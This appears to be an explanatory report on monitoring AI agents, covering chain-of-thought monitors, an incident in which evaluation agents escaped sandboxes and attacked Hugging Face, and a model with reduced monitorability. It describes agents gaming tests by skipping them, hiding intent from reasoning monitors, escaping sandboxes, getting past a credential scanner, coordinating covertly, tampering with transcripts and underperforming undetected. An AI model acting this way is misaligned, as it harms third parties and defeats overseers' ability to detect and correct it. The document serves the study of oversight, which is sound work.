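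Combining monitors helps, but some events don't appear in any of their logs. Suppose record 9 is a row in a remote database. If the agent calls the delete tool, the gateway and the harness can both receive "delete record 9". If the agent instead runs a script that connects to the database, the harness receives only the script's name, and the kernel monitor receives only a connection to the database server. Neither log contains the deletion, so approve-before-delete can't be checked from them. The database processes every deletion, whether it comes from the tool or a script, so it would be a better place for this check, provided that it also receives the approvals.

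## Reports on monitoring from deployed agents

Unlike researchers running a benchmark, a company that uses agents every day doesn't know which runs contain a violation, and what it publishes about its monitors mostly concerns violations that somebody eventually noticed. OpenAI has published several detailed accounts of this kind, including one of an attack that its agents carried out on another company in July 2026.

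Suppose an agent deletes record 9 without approval and the company doesn't find out in time. There are three possible reasons:

- *Unrecorded*: no log contains the deletion.
- *Unread*: a log contains it, but no person or monitor reads that log until much later.
- *Unrecognised*: a person or monitor reads the entry and takes it for normal work, or for something minor.

Each problem needs a different remedy. Moving the monitor can fix a failure to record deletions, but a better judge can't help if it never receives the log.

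### What a judge gains from the agent's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act or answer. This text, called the *chain of thought*, gives a monitor a running commentary on what the program is trying to do, which ordinary software never provides. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues measured how much it helps.

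GPT-4o monitored a newer OpenAI model during *reinforcement learning*, which is training by trial and error with rewards. The newer model had to write code that passed a set of tests, and it discovered two ways to cheat. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the program skip them. Both spread to nearly all of the training tasks. One version of the monitor saw only the model's tool calls and final outputs, and the other also saw its chain of thought.

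| | Judge with actions only | Judge with actions and chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Early exits caught | 40% | 93% |
| Skipped tests caught | 80% | 97% |
| Both together | 60% | 95% |
| Share of alarms that were one of these two cheats | 81% | 77% |

The judge that saw only actions missed 40% of the cheating. These were unrecognised violations, since all of the cheating was in code the judge had read. The second judge's task was much easier because the chain of thought often stated the plan outright. The last row probably understates the precision of both judges, because they were looking for any kind of cheating, but the row counts an alarm about anything other than the two known tricks as false.

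The comparison was possible only because a simple text search could find both cheats afterwards, and Baker and colleagues treated its results as the correct answers. Once somebody knew what to look for, a few characters of pattern matching did better than either judge. The judge's advantage is in finding cheats nobody has thought of yet. It detected the skipped tests before the researchers did, and it also found several cheats that worked only on particular tasks. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the judge and the researchers may both have missed other cheats, so the 95% applies to two known cheats, not to misbehaviour in general.

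OpenAI's researchers also used the judge in training, lowering the reward whenever the chain of thought revealed an intention to cheat. The model then cheated less often, but as OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) explains, the judge could detect almost none of the remaining cheating because the model had stopped mentioning it. The judge read only the reasoning, so one that also read the actions might have caught more. OpenAI recommended that developers not train models strongly on what their chains of thought contain.

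Even without such training, a developer who fixes only the loopholes that the judge finds may end up with a model that uses those it misses. Baker and colleagues had seen no evidence of this, although it would be hard to detect.

### Harmless steps that add up

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a small group inside the company tried one of its models that could work on a single problem for days. The model did things that the tests before its release had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access to it.

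In one case, the model had found a better way to train a small language model as part of a public competition. Its instructions were to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the competition's rules required submitting them on the public website GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already read it, and six later record entries cite it. "Never post outside Slack" is a safety property, so the violation could not be undone even though it was detected quickly.

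In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked its first attempt because the command contained a login credential. The model then found a way past the scanner, and wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that its next steps were meant to do this.

The scanner checked each command separately, with no memory of earlier events, and found nothing wrong with the later ones. Even the approve-before-delete rule requires that memory. OpenAI concluded that a monitor for such models has to consider the whole sequence of actions and where it is leading.

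OpenAI restored limited access only after adding a monitor that reads the run as it happens. If the run seems to be getting around a restriction, the monitor can pause it and alert the user. The user then decides whether the run should continue, but also has an interest in getting the task finished.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by putting the model back into a small number of situations in which it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour than before, though OpenAI gives no numbers, and it judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one of the three misses OpenAI describes, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it was allowed to stop on a machine, but the command timed out before it took effect. The command might have done real damage if another agent had issued it, or the same agent in another run, so the low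 rating seems to depend partly on luck.

OpenAI also reports no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. That finding covers only what people and monitors noticed during this limited internal use. OpenAI published the post on 20 July 2026, the same day it found evidence that other OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

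### Three warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

The agents in that attack were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit security holes in software. They ran in sandboxes that were supposed to block access to the internet and to each other. But they could all install software packages from one shared server, and they found ways to use it to leave each other messages and reach the internet.

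METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents took part in the exchange and about 700 of them joined the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Its investigators think the agents mainly wanted to find out how ExploitGym was scored, because many had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly.

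In its technical report on the incident, published in August 2026, OpenAI lists several occasions on which its staff had already noticed something:

| Date (2026) | What they noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| around 26 May | An internal team observed an agent using a message board on the package server, and cases of forbidden internet access. | Agents continued to do both. |
| 27 June | A security tool reported a scan of the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other systems. | The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. |
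| 5 July | The package server had failed, and responders found that somebody had gained administrator access to it. | They rebuilt the server and removed a shared credential. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. |
| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual activity linked to the package server's access rights. | Responders stopped the evaluation and connected it with Hugging Face the next day. |

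The first three warnings came before the attack, and in each case people looked at the evidence within days at most. We class them as unrecognised violations, although "unrecognised" is a little unfair to the responders of 27 June, who correctly worked out what the agents were doing but misjudged how much it mattered. Their finding also doesn't seem to have reached many people. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know on 5 and 6 July about the message board or how significant the communication between agents was. The agents reached the internet again on 8 July, about a day after the evaluations resumed.

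A formal rule such as "An agent in this test never contacts an outside server" could have helped here, because applying it requires no judgement about severity. The first violation in May would have been enough to establish a breach. OpenAI's sandbox was meant to enforce roughly this rule, but the agents could reach the internet through the package server without making the forbidden connection themselves.

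### Eight days without an alarm about the attack

The agents first ran a command on Hugging Face's machines at 16:07 UTC on 11 July. OpenAI's security tool raised its alarm almost eight days later, at 12:03 on 19 July, because agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The attack itself triggered none of the alarms in OpenAI's report.

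Hugging Face noticed the intrusion much sooner. It cut off the intruders on 13 July and published an account on 16 July, without knowing whose model was responsible. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.

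The two companies connected the intrusion to OpenAI's agents on 20 July by comparing records. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among the files its agents had stored outside the company, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because an intruder had taken them. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server during its investigation. Neither company could have been sure from its own logs. Hugging Face's logs showed the intrusion but not who owned the intruder, and OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but hadn't read them with the intrusion in mind.

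Responding to an alarm also takes time. On 19 July, responders began to stop the evaluation at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alarm. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took full control of one of the machines that ran the package server. The security tool was an asynchronous monitor, so the agents kept working while people investigated its alarm.

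### Records that nobody had read

The agents wrote at length about what they were doing during the attack. METR found that they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway. OpenAI likewise describes the agents as "highly explicit" about their attempts to deceive the test's scoring system, so most of the attack was on record at OpenAI but unread.

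OpenAI's explanation is that it had been monitoring chains of thought for some time, but mainly where its staff used agents for coding, and had paid less attention to training and testing. So it matters which agents are monitored, as well as how many of each agent's actions are covered. A company can have excellent coverage of its programmers' assistants while hundreds of agents in a test have no monitor.

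Before the attack, the training records of the main model behind it also already contained evidence that the model sought forbidden access. After the incident, OpenAI used language models to search the chains of thought from millions of past training and evaluation runs. In one training run, the model had probed its surroundings for forbidden access in a growing share of cases as training went on. Some of these attempts had earned a reward, which made the behaviour more likely.

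The amount of material helps explain why nobody had simply read it. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days between 29 July and 16 August. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long. A transcript of a million tokens has roughly 750,000 words and would take one person about 50 hours to read, and many were several times that length.

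### When the reader is also a language model

METR's team therefore had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided for free. About 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of the same model.

The results were mixed. One of these readers overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and METR didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In a more worrying case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. One reader didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked a second reader to check, it suggested that the first had perhaps been too harsh, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

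As in the benchmark replays, an approval counted even though whoever gave it had no right to. METR found no case of a reader lying, but says it might have missed one.

The records were also incomplete. METR estimated how much was missing by picking 100 messages at random from the message board and searching the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection had produced well over 95% of the board's relevant activity, but that the transcripts contained only a bit over 90%, because some had gaps or ended early. The collection also didn't cover the agents' communication in other places, which METR considers a small share of the total.

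In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent had tampered with its tools so that the transcript recorded a command or its output incorrectly. All the cases METR found were small tests and easy to spot. The count comes from a sweep by model judges, which missed some cases that METR knows of, so the true number is probably higher.

OpenAI, by contrast, reports that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both statements could be true if those monitors use a different record from the transcripts METR received. If they use the same one, OpenAI's statement is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report when it wrote its own, and checking OpenAI's claims was not part of its assignment.

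A false record is worse for a monitor than a missing one, because a false record leaves no gap in the numbering and the monitor will give a definite verdict on something that never happened. A record made outside the agent's reach, such as Hugging Face's own log, is much harder for the agent to change.

METR's independence had limits too. OpenAI set the dates under investigation, chose how to search for the transcripts and could remove anything non-public from the published text. The investigation did not cover whether the safeguards had worked. METR took no payment and says that nothing important to its conclusions was removed without a note. It also says that it knew while drafting that a report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of its judgement calls.

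### Pause unless the alarm is clearly false

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to the kind of work in which the attack took place. Under requirements it described in August 2026, a monitor must watch all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model that was then unreleased, it must watch every use with tools.

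The procedure after an alarm has also changed:

1. The system aims to alert people within 30 minutes after the monitor surfaces something suspicious.
2. If a critical security boundary has probably been crossed, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams at once.
3. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

The last step may matter most. The evaluation on 27 June continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop, whereas the new procedure would have stopped it unless somebody had shown that continuing was safe. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

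OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents had reached the internet three days before the break-in and discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI built the current system after studying this attack, so the claim is weak evidence that the monitor would catch an unfamiliar one. In a similar test, a model judge that reviews risky tool calls in OpenAI's products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tried. OpenAI calls that result preliminary.

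The report doesn't give a false alarm rate for either system, and people can follow the procedure only if that rate is low enough. The ExploitGym tests launched tens of thousands of agents. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 runs, the teams would have 200 false alarms to rule out at 30 minutes each, and they would soon be pausing harmless tests or looking for reasons not to pause them. OpenAI acknowledged that the first version of its monitor for long-running models interrupted users too often.

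The monitoring also uses a lot of compute. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports OpenAI's own estimate, and overhead that large is an incentive to monitor less when alarms are rare.

### GPT-6 Astra reveals less of its reasoning

All of this relies on agents writing down what they intend. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published with the model's release on 3 September, states that the model has lower *monitorability* than GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability here means how much the chain of thought reveals about misbehaviour, which is different from the monitorability of a formal property.

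OpenAI found that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides messages in innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

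The overview stresses that the evidence comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. The longer technical document that accompanies the model sounds less reassuring. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes it as reporting decreases on the company's standard monitorability tests, and as giving results both with and without pressure to evade. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the phrase "substantial decrease". So the decline probably doesn't come only from telling the model to evade monitoring.

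This also makes OpenAI's good news about Astra harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. Suppose that Sol misbehaved in 100 tasks and the monitor caught 80 of them. Astra then received 40 flags:

- If the monitor still catches 80% of cases, Astra misbehaved in 50 tasks, and the improvement is real.
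- If the monitor now catches only 40%, Astra misbehaved in 100 tasks, exactly as many as Sol.

The number of flags is the same in both cases. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra respects its limits better, including tests in realistic workplace settings, and the truth may well be closer to the first case. But when a model becomes harder to monitor, a drop in flags is much weaker evidence that it respects its limits.

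OpenAI has responded by extending misalignment monitoring to all of Astra's outside use with tools. It also calls for ways to check models without relying on the chain of thought. More monitoring leaves fewer violations unread, but it does much less about violations that a judge reads and doesn't recognise, which are more likely when the chain of thought reveals less.

### How one could count the misses

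None of these accounts can give the share of violations that the monitors miss in ordinary use, because a miss is recorded only when somebody finds it another way. The attack on Hugging Face became public because the victim announced it. The much less noticeable events of May and June appear in a report that OpenAI wrote because of the attack. Nobody can tell how many similar events happened at OpenAI or elsewhere without a victim noticing.

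Reviewers can estimate how many violations a monitor misses by carefully examining a random sample of the runs it passed. If they find no violations in $n$ runs, they can be 95% confident that the share of passed runs containing one is below about $3/n$. With 300 runs, that limit is 1%. Showing that fewer than 1 in 10,000 passed runs contain a violation would take about 30,000 clean runs. People can't read that many long transcripts, and model judges may miss the same violations as the monitor.

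Developers can also plant violations, as OpenAI did when it told Astra to carry out sabotage. Because they know how many violations there were, they can calculate the share that the monitor caught. But as with the artificial bugs that Lipp and colleagues discuss, good results on planted violations may not carry over to real ones. A model that misbehaves on instruction may leave different traces from one that decides to misbehave while trying to pass a test, as the agents did in July.
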